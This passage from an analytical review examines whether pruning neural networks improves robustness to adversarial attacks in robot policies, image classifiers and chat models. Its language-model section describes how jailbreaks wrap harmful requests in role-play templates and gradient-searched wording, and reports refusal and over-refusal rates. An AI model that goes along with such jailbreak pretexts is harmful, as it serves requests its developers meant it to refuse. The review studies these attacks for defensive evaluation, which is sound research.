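With the settings used in the experiments, the bound is probably too loose to rule anything out. The discount factor is 0.99, which makes $\alpha$ about 19,800 times the largest reward available in one step. But the discounted total is at most 100 times that reward in either direction, so the gap can't exceed 200 times the reward. The action distribution has a spread of 0.1, which makes $c$ about 4. With a budget of 0.075, the theorem improves on this 200-fold limit only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.034. The network's average action would then change by less than 3.4% of any change in its observations, and such a policy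 would be unlikely to keep a robot upright.

A smaller gap between a policy's rewards with and without an attack also doesn't mean that the policy does better under attack. Suppose an unpruned policy earns 3,000 without an attack and 2,000 with one, while a pruned policy earns 1,200 and 1,000. Pruning has reduced the gap from 1,000 to 200, but it has also halved the reward under attack. In the extreme case, a policy with no weights left can't be affected by the adversary because its actions don't depend on its observations, but it doesn't do anything useful.

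Another theorem in the paper does bound performance under attack. The bound adds a term for the performance lost through pruning, which grows with the size of the removed weights and with how strongly the outputs depend on them. Despite the paper's title, this bound can get worse as pruning continues.

### Rewards under attack

The experiments used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, which runs. The $L_\infty$ budgets were 0.075, 0.05 and 0.15, respectively. Of the four attacks, one adds random noise, and the other three use the policy or estimates of its future reward to choose harmful observations.

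Pruning took place during training, which can enlarge the remaining weights, so the theorem does not cover the whole procedure. However, the pruned and unpruned policies apparently both trained for 50 million steps, whereas most of the image experiments do not control for training length.

For each pruning criterion, the paper reports a "sweet spot", the sparsity with the best average of clean and attacked performance. These are the total rewards at that sparsity, averaged over five seeds, where 1.00 is the reward of an unpruned policy trained to keep its action probabilities stable under perturbation:

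| Robot | Criterion | Weights removed | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Magnitude, removed weights keep learning | 90% | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| Hopper | Gradient-based | 85% | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude, removed weights keep learning | 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
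| Walker2d | Gradient-based | 30% | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude, removed weights keep learning | 50% | 1.01 | 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah | Gradient-based | 85% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

Pruned policies earned higher rewards under attack in eleven of the twelve rows, often by a quarter or more. On Hopper, pruning also helped policies trained without the stability penalty, so the benefit doesn't depend on robust training. But the comparison favours the pruned policies, because their results are the best from many sparsities, picked after seeing the results, while the unpruned baseline has only one sparsity.

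The paper places the sweet spots at moderate sparsity, between 30% and 70%, but half of those in its table are at 85% or 90%. It also calls random pruning the least reliable criterion, although random pruning has the highest reward under attack on all three robots. If the best sparsity and criterion are this unstable, much of the variation between rows is probably noise.

The theorem's gap between clean reward and reward under attack is a poor measure of success. On Walker2d, magnitude pruning raised clean reward by 33% and reward under attack by 24%, so the gap grew even though the pruned policy did better in both conditions. Much of the benefit came from better control in general rather than from resistance to attack.

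The paper also reports the worst seed for each combination and concludes that lucky seeds do not explain the gains. But in seven of the twelve combinations, the worst seed's reward under attack was lower than the unpruned baseline's, and on Walker2d it was as little as 22% of the baseline's. Some shortfall is normal if that baseline is an average over seeds, but then the comparison does not support the conclusion. The gains also depended on the attack, and a real adversary could choose the one that pruning helps least against. On Hopper, the gains were largest against two of the attacks that use the policy, and smaller and less consistent against the one that minimises estimated future reward.

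### WANDA and refusal in chat models

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak hides such a request inside a pretext, such as role-play, so that the model answers anyway. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) tested whether pruning makes models refuse jailbreaks more often.

They used WANDA, an ordinary criterion whose name stands for pruning by weights and activations. It runs some text through the model and gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

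$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. For each output, it then removes the incoming weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one weight is 0.2 and its input has a norm of 10, while another is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 1. Their scores are 2 and 0.5, so WANDA removes the larger weight first, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one.

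Hasan and colleagues pruned three models from 2023, each with 7 billion weights: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so pruning them by 20% removes only about 6% of the whole model. They did not fine-tune the models, so extra training cannot explain any change.

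They wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, such as misinformation and cybercrime, and put each into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. They show the refusal rates in charts and describe the pattern as follows:

| Model | Refusal before pruning | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat | Highest of the three | Rises up to 20% sparsity, then falls below the unpruned level at 30% |
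| Vicuna 1.3 | Between the other two | Moderate rise, up to 20% sparsity |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Lowest of the three | Little change |

For LLaMA-2, the paper reports an average increase of 8.5% across the five categories but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. The rise and fall resemble the curve for image classifiers, but here the templates are fixed and nobody optimised them against the pruned model, so the result shows resistance only to familiar jailbreaks.

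Two further tests on LLaMA-2 give much weaker evidence. When Hasan and colleagues put tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into their templates, the unpruned model failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts. It failed on 16, 14 and 25 at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, and differences this small could easily be chance. They also ran an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to search for effective wording. The attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests before pruning, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at sparsities of 10% to 40%. They report the zero at 30% as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about 0.09 even without correcting for the four comparisons. In the template test, 30% was also the only sparsity at which LLaMA-2 failed more often than it did unpruned.

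Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps in proportion to how safe the model was to begin with. LLaMA-2 Chat had safety training based on human feedback, and Vicuna and Mistral did not. It makes sense that pruning can strengthen a tendency to refuse only if the model already has one. But the conclusion rests on three models, and Mistral may have gained no safety because pruning barely affected it. At 20% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, rose by 3.1% for LLaMA-2 and 2.7% for Vicuna, but by only 0.05% for Mistral.

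### Sharper attention or weaker understanding

Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning acts as regularisation and makes LLaMA-2 less easily distracted by the pretext. They found that attention became more concentrated after pruning. They also measured how much of the attention from tokens in the harmful task went to other tokens in the task, rather than to the template. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, where refusal also peaked.

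The match is suggestive, but it covers only a few sparsities of one model. Pruning the attention layers was bound to change attention, and the experiment does not show that this change caused the refusals. Measuring attention in Mistral would help. If it also shifted towards the harmful task there but refusals did not increase, sharper attention would not be enough to improve safety.

Their second piece of evidence is that the pruned model gave higher perplexity than the original to harmful tasks inside jailbreak templates, when the two models had given similar perplexity to the tasks alone. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as a greater ability to detect unnatural text. But higher perplexity means only that the model predicts the text less well, which one would also expect if it understood the template less well.

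WANDA was also tested on linear regression with correlated inputs. Removing 30% of the weights lowered the average error on new data in 11 of 12 settings, by about 2% at most. This shows that WANDA can regularise a simple model, but the experiment involved no attacks or refusals.

The rival explanation is that a pruned model fails to follow a complicated pretext and responds only to the obviously harmful request inside it. Hasan and colleagues reject this because the pruned models did nearly as well on standard benchmarks. For LLaMA-2, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell only from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% sparsity. But multiple-choice questions don't require a model to keep up an elaborate role. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which take several steps, fell from 19.7% to 18.2% at 20% sparsity and to 15.5% at 30%.

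The scoring counted an answer that attempted the harmful task but got it wrong as a successful jailbreak. This rules out a cruder version of the rival explanation, that pruned models appeared safer just because they gave poor answers. Refusals also fell at 30% pruning, so weaker understanding does not always produce more refusals, though by then pruning may also have damaged the ability to refuse.

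Testing the pruned model on harmless requests in the same templates would help separate the explanations. If it played the role as well as before and refused only the harmful tasks, confusion would be an unlikely cause of the gain. If it also stopped playing the role or refused harmless tasks more often, lost ability or general caution would be more likely. Hasan and colleagues do not report such a test.

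### Newer models

Later studies of ordinary pruning mostly find that it makes models refuse less. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested LLaMA-2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-14B with pruning that adapts to each input. The models' decisions about what to refuse became less accurate as pruning increased. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, LLaMA-2 accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 21.6% when the method protected the parts of the model important for refusal.

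*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied WANDA to a model that takes both images and text. These are its responses to harmful requests, in per cent:

| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |

Harmful answers fell by eight points between 30% and 50% sparsity, but this doesn't show an improvement in safety, because refusals also fell and more than a fifth of the outputs no longer made sense.

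In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed blocks of layers from four small chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. The damage was so severe that the models also lost nearly all their ability in mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about mild pruning.

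In their tests, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones that resembled them. After pruning and retraining without safety data, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the model is used. A single safety score can hide these changes, so refusals of harmless prompts matter too.

A safety-aware criterion can have a much larger effect than ordinary WANDA. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed WANDA scores separately on a model's own unsafe and safe answers, then removed weights with a high ratio of unsafe to safe score. The weight's size appears in both scores and nearly cancels, so the ratio mainly identifies inputs that are more active during unsafe answers. The method pruned one component at a time, without fine-tuning, until it had removed about 3%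 of the weights.

In Mistral Instruct v0.2, the model for which ordinary WANDA did almost nothing, this reduced unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17%. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked suspicious rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Much of the gain could therefore come from the model becoming more cautious overall. In a Llama-3 variant that fine-tuning had made less safe, however, unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 3.67%, and refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 43.0% to 24.3%. Its usefulness score dropped from 8.61 to 7.13.

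*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) also found a safety-aware criterion better than WANDA. On one jailbreak benchmark at 50% sparsity, WANDA's defence rate was about 22% lower than the safety-aware criterion's on two vision-language models. By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights that suppress harmful output makes models refuse less, and that this takes far fewer weights than an earlier method removed.

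Researchers disagree about how concentrated the tendency to refuse is. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, argue that it can depend on a few neurons, and they train models to spread it more widely so that pruning does less damage. But in the vision-language model compressed with WANDA, removing 30 components that seemed critical for safety affected refusals no more than removing random ones. If refusal does depend on a few parts in some models, an ordinary pruning criterion that happens to remove them could make a model much less safe with little effect on its other abilities.

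Si and colleagues also tested four automated jailbreak attacks on Mistral. Success rates fell from 46–54% to 0.7–22% after pruning. They name the original Mistral as the attacks' target and don't say whether they reran the searches on the pruned model. If they reused the old prompts, part of the drop may have occurred because those prompts were found for a different model, as with transferred attacks on image classifiers.

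## Whether the gain is reliable enough for a defence

Jordao and Pedrini proposed pruning as a defence. Merkle and colleagues wrote that it is not a defence mechanism, but still concluded that security-sensitive applications might benefit from a carefully chosen pruning strategy. For pruning to protect a network against a capable attacker, the gain in robustness has to:

- survive fresh attacks, computed on the pruned network itself;
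- survive stronger attacks than the one that first revealed it;
- appear across random seeds and architectures;
- be large enough to matter at a realistic budget.

The evidence from attacks made directly on pruned networks is mildly favourable. Guo and colleagues, Jordao and Pedrini, and Merkle and colleagues all found small gains under such attacks. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) found none in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, where they removed the smallest weights from a standard-trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and did not retrain it. Lightly pruned versions did about as well as the full network, both on clean images and under attack. Their explanation is that the attacker can compute the gradient of the pruned network, and the perturbation still passes through the surviving weights. The other experiments mostly included retraining, so this result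 adds to the suspicion that retraining accounts for part of the gain.

### How gradient masking works

An attack that follows gradients can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on useless gradients. They adapted their attacks to each of these and broke six completely and one partially.

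A gradient can be unreliable in three ways. It may be missing or wrong because the network contains a step that cannot be differentiated or because of numerical problems. It may be random because the network behaves differently each time it runs. Or it may shrink to nothing or grow out of control over a very long computation.

PGD can fail for numerical reasons even on an ordinary network. Suppose the margin of an image is 2, and retraining multiplies every score by 100. The network's decisions stay the same, but the margin becomes 200. The gradient of the usual loss then contains a factor of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Single-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples haven't changed. An attack that uses differences between scores,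 such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, avoids this problem.

Masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating it as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step ones. A multi-step attack can do everything that a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
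- Gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones. An attacker who can see the gradients has more information and should do at least as well.
- Accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the picture with one of another class, so a network that still scores above zero has defeated the search rather than the attacker.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
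- Increasing the budget does not increase the attack's success.

They caution that these signs may not catch every case. Passing all five tests makes masking less likely but does not rule it out.

### Whether pruned networks mask their gradients

Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because, they wrote, gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". They did not test this, but it is a reasonable assumption for permanent pruning, which only sets some weights to zero. The network remains as differentiable as before and always gives the same output for the same image.

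Differentiable networks can still mask their gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable image classifiers that had no component known to disrupt gradients. Masking can also be unintentional. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies it in networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data, not to resist adversarial examples. A closer parallel to pruning is the use of binary weights, which also compresses a network. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a finding that networks with binary weights mask gradients more strongly than full-precision ones, and describes the resulting robustness as only apparent.

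However, the published results on pruned networks show little sign of gradient masking. When Wang, Ding and colleagues attacked heavily pruned MNIST networks in 2018, PGD fooled them almost every time, while an attack that used only the networks' predictions left them with more than half of their accuracy. PGD uses gradients, so it is normally the stronger attack when they aren't masked. In Jordao and Pedrini's tests, the pruned ResNet56 scored 25.28% on FGSM examples made for it and 32.73% on examples made for the unpruned network. If its gradients had been useless, the examples made for it would probably have been less effective than those made for the unpruned network.

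Masking probably doesn't explain Merkle and colleagues' gains, although their results are mixed. With half of ResNet18's weights removed, robustness rose at all four budgets under PGD but fell at three of four under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This would be expected if retraining had enlarged the scores and flattened the loss that PGD follows. But robustness also rose at all four budgets under the Brendel-Bethge attack, which, like Carlini-Wagner, uses differences between scores. The three attacks also limit different norms, which can produce opposite results even in a linear model. Merkle and colleagues could have tested for masking more directly by running one gradient-free attack.

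The assumption is least safe when the pruning procedure involves long retraining or a learned mask, because either can change the scale of the scores. Merkle and colleagues tested $L_\infty$ budgets only up to 1/255, so their results do not show whether accuracy reaches zero at large budgets.

### The case of stochastic activation pruning

A method with a similar name shows how misleading a fresh attack can be. Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning as a defence for networks that are already trained. It removes no weights. Each time the network processes an image, the method randomly sets some of the neurons' outputs to zero, and it mostly keeps the large ones. It makes $r$ random draws in each layer, with replacement, and keeps every output drawn at least once. The probability of keeping output $j$ is

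$$q_j = 1 - (1-p_j)^r, \qquad p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

where $h_j$ is the value of the output. The method divides the surviving outputs by $q_j$ to make up for the missing ones.

In a made-up layer with outputs 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the probabilities of keeping each output are about 94%, 66% and 27%. The output of 1 is dropped nearly three times out of four, and when it is kept, the next layer receives 3.7 instead of 1. Its average value is still 1, but any single run of the network may be far from the average. An attacker who computes a gradient gets the gradient of one random version of the network.

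The reported robustness was striking. Dhillon and colleagues ran a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, for pixel values from 0 to 255:

| Network under attack | Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-20 | Itself | 31.0% |
| With stochastic activation pruning | Itself | 76.7% |
| With stochastic activation pruning | Ordinary ResNet-20 | 50.8% |

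In the last two rows, examples made for the ordinary network did much more damage than examples made for the protected one, although the attacker targeting the protected network knew more. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to attacks on the protected network being noisier and requiring more computation. They had averaged ten random versions of the gradient at each step. Their explanation is sensible, but it means that the 76.7% partly measured how hard the gradient was to estimate.

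Athalye and colleagues soon reported that their attack reduced the accuracy of the defence to zero. But Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the attackers had weakened the defence by leaving out a step that averages its predictions over many runs. The published attack mostly failed against the correct version. However, adversarial examples made for the unprotected network worked better than those made directly against the defence, which again suggested masking. An attack adapted to the defence then cut its accuracy to 0.1%.

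Permanent pruning does not have this weakness, because it leaves a single fixed network whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly. So the failure of stochastic activation pruning is not evidence that permanent pruning masks gradients. But it does show that a 46-point gain under a fresh, multi-step attack can disappear under an attack designed for that defence. The gains from permanent pruning are about 3 points, and very few people have tried to break them.

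### What stronger attacks did to published results

Piras and colleagues have twice re-tested methods that combine pruning with adversarial training. In 2023, Piras and colleagues ran an extended version of AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against the same twelve pruned networks in which they had studied which images change class. Robust accuracy was lower than the originally reported figure for eleven of the twelve. In their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues pruned new networks with the published code of eleven methods and ran AutoAttack on the whole test set. These are some of the results at a budget of 8/255, in per cent:

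| Re-test | Method and network | Weights removed | Claimed | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ATMC, ResNet18 | 95% | 42.75 | 35.70 | −7.05 |
| 2023 | ADMM, ResNet18 | 90% | 43.37 | 44.07 | +0.70 |
| 2023 | ADMM, VGG-16 | 95% | 43.96 | 38.20 | −5.76 |
| 2023 | HYDRA, VGG-16 | 90% | 49.50 | 46.70 | −2.80 |
| 2024 | TwinRep, ResNet18 | 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | −6.37 |
| 2024 | FlyingBird, ResNet18 | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | −4.48 |
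| 2024 | RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | −5.47 |

(The differences come from subtracting the two accuracies. A few of those printed in the papers are slightly wrong.)

Not all of each drop is due to the stronger attack. The 2024 tests used new networks, so differences in training also contributed. Each accuracy from 2023 was measured on 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. But drops of 3 to 7 points in nearly every case are too consistent to be due to chance.

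The results do not consistently support the idea that sparser networks mask their gradients more. In the 2023 results, the drop was larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% for all six pairs of networks, but in the 2024 results it was smaller at 95% for RobustBird, TwinRep and FlyingBird on ResNet18.

If PGD overestimates the robustness of pruned and unpruned networks by the same amount, the measured difference between them is still correct. But a gain of only 3 points could come entirely from unequal overestimates, for example 4 points for the unpruned network and 7 for the pruned one.

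The 2024 tables give robustness under AutoAttack for both the pruned networks and the adversarially trained networks they came from. Five of the methods prune weights from an already trained network. Of their 30 pruned networks on CIFAR-10, only HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity was more robust than its original, by 1.03 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, 6 of 23 were more robust, by at most 3.87 points. Pruning an already trained network can therefore increase its robustness to a strong attack, but it usually doesn't.

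Nobody has done the same for standard-trained networks. The original papers tested only 9 of the survey's 26 methods against AutoAttack, though a few of the others came out before AutoAttack did. The one method that trains only on clean images, SR-GKP, was not among the nine, and its paper used fewer than ten steps of PGD. Piras and colleagues couldn't get its code to work on their networks. They also object that the claim that pruning helps without adversarial training is based on tests with FGSM, which is true of Jordao and Pedrini's results.

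The re-tests also give reason for caution about complicated pruning criteria. Piras and colleagues combined simple magnitude pruning with LAMP, a low-compute formula for setting how much to remove from each layer. With 99% of ResNet18's weights removed, this combination reached 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, beating five of the ten specialised weight-pruning methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had trouble reproducing the published results of two of those five, but most papers proposing complicated criteria had not compared them with a simple one.

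### Seeds and architectures

Most of the gains from mild pruning are no larger than the variation between training runs, and VGG16 became less robust in the same tests that favoured ResNet56. Newer experiments point the same way. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* gives averages and standard deviations over five runs for a small, adversarially trained network on MNIST. Its accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 was:

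| Weights removed | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17% ± 0.92 |
| 20% | 92.25% ± 1.52 |
| 40% | 91.26% ± 1.27 |
| 60% | 92.32% ± 1.27 |
| 80% | 89.59% ± 1.28 |

The best of the four pruned settings beat the unpruned network by 1.15 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because there were four chances to find one.

Repeating a whole experiment can change the result by even more. In the 2024 survey, HARP's ResNet18 with 90% of its weights removed scored 45.40% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In tests that members of the same group published a year later, HARP scored 49.47% with the same architecture, dataset, sparsity and attack. The unpruned networks scored almost the same, at 49.48% and 49.36%. HARP therefore lowered robustness by about 4 points in the first experiment and not at all in the second. Details of fine-tuning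 probably explain the difference, which is larger than the gain that Merkle and colleagues found.

### The gain next to adversarial training

Suppose Merkle and colleagues' three-point gain under PGD at 1/255 is real. The pruned network's accuracy fell by about 19 points between 0.5/255 and 1/255. If it keeps falling at that rate, an attacker would need a budget of about 1.08/255, which is about 8% larger, to reduce it to the unpruned network's accuracy at 1/255.

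The budget of 1/255 is also the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold, because the file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The other three $L_\infty$ budgets in those experiments were even smaller, so an attacker could use them only by feeding numbers directly to the network or by exploiting a processing step, such as resizing, before the image reaches it.

The usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 benchmarks is 8/255, where a standard-trained network gets almost nothing right under a strong attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that plain adversarial training with PGD gave an 18-layer residual network 46.95% robust accuracy at this limit under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 over three seeds, and 22.29% at 16/255. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry and colleagues'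 version in 2018, so the basic method has held up well over time.

More elaborate versions of adversarial training do better. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and found robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% for a different selection of models. At this budget, adversarial training adds roughly 45 to 70 points. The nearest thing to a comparable result from pruning a standard-trained network without attacks is Sazdar and colleagues' gain of about 7 points on PACS.

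One advantage of pruning is that it need not reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares robust CIFAR-10 models with standard-trained ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust models' clean accuracy is 4.8 to 7.8 points lower. For a developer who can't accept that loss but might still want the robustness pruning offers, adversarial training with a budget of about 1/255 would be a more sensible choice. It should reduce clean accuracy only a little, as Lunk and colleagues found for small budgets. It would probably also increase robustness more than mild pruning, since it is designed for that purpose, and a direct comparison would be easy to run.

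### Attackers who do not know the pruned network

Pruning might still help against a weaker attacker who has the public, unpruned model but not the pruned one. In tests of such attacks, however, Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet56 still misclassified two thirds of the images, and Vora and colleagues found almost no benefit from pruning.

Keeping the pruning mask secret gives weak protection because a pruned network behaves too much like the original. An attacker can succeed with a slightly wrong guess at the mask, which would be useless if the mask were a cryptographic key, because adversarial examples made on one network often work on a similar one. Piras and colleagues tested networks in 2023 that had lost at least nine tenths of their weights, and on 90% to 95% of clean images the pruned network and its original were either both right or both wrong. A mildly pruned network should resemble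 its original even more closely. The random choices in stochastic activation pruning were also secret until the moment of use, yet in Dhillon and Carlini's tests, 70% of the adversarial examples made on the original network produced the class that the attacker wanted.

The mask may not be much of a secret, because magnitude pruning is a public rule that anyone with the original weights can apply. The attacker would have to guess the sparsity and would not know the exact weights after fine-tuning, but could make adversarial examples that work on several likely versions of the pruned network. An attacker who can only send images to the product and read its answers can still use a gradient-free attack.

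Secrecy might still stop an attacker who reuses old examples without checking them. But so might almost any change to the network, such as retraining it from a different random start, which would probably change the network more than mild pruning does.

### A test that could settle the question

Published experiments each leave out at least one of the checks needed to show that pruning itself makes a standard-trained network more robust.

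1. **Four networks from each starting point.** Train a network on clean images, then make a pruned version, an unpruned version with the same extra training and learning-rate schedule, and a version with random weights or units removed. The random version should lose the same share from each layer and get the same retraining. The original network serves as the baseline.

2. **A small dense network.** Train a narrower network from scratch with as many weights as the pruned one has left, for the same total number of epochs. If it is equally robust, the benefit comes from being small, and nobody needs to prune a large network to get it.

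3. **Fresh attacks of different kinds.** *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats standard advice to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that they have converged. AutoAttack covers much of this, because it combines two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest perturbation and the gradient-free Square Attack. A long PGD run with many restarts should accompany it, because masking can also mislead a fixed package of attacks. The test should also include the examples made on the unpruned network, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

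4. **Checks for masking.** Results should get worse for the network as the number of steps and the budget increase, and reach zero at a very large budget. *Auto-ART* also compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not, and has a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between them.

5. **Several budgets.** These could run from 0.5/255 to 8/255, with $L_2$ budgets as well. In the 2024 survey by Piras and colleagues, HARP was the most robust of three leading methods at small budgets, FlyingBird around 8/255 and HYDRA at larger ones, so a single budget can decide which method appears to win.

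6. **Enough seeds and images.** If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, as it did for Guo and colleagues' unpruned LeNet-5, a comparison of independent networks needs seven or eight seeds per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. It needs nearly 60 to detect a gain of one point. Deriving the pruned and control networks from the same original should reduce these numbers. The test should use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and at least three architectures.

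7. **A sparsity chosen in advance.** The experimenter should pick it on separate validation images. Otherwise, the best of six or seven pruning levels will often beat the baseline by luck.

On CIFAR-10, standard-trained networks will probably all score close to zero at 8/255, whether pruned or not. Tests at small budgets are therefore needed to detect any effect of pruning, while tests at large budgets would show whether that effect is useful as a defence. If the pruned network beat the unpruned control by 3 points at 1/255 and both were near zero at 4/255, pruning would have a real effect on robustness, but an attacker could overcome it with a change to the image that few people would notice.
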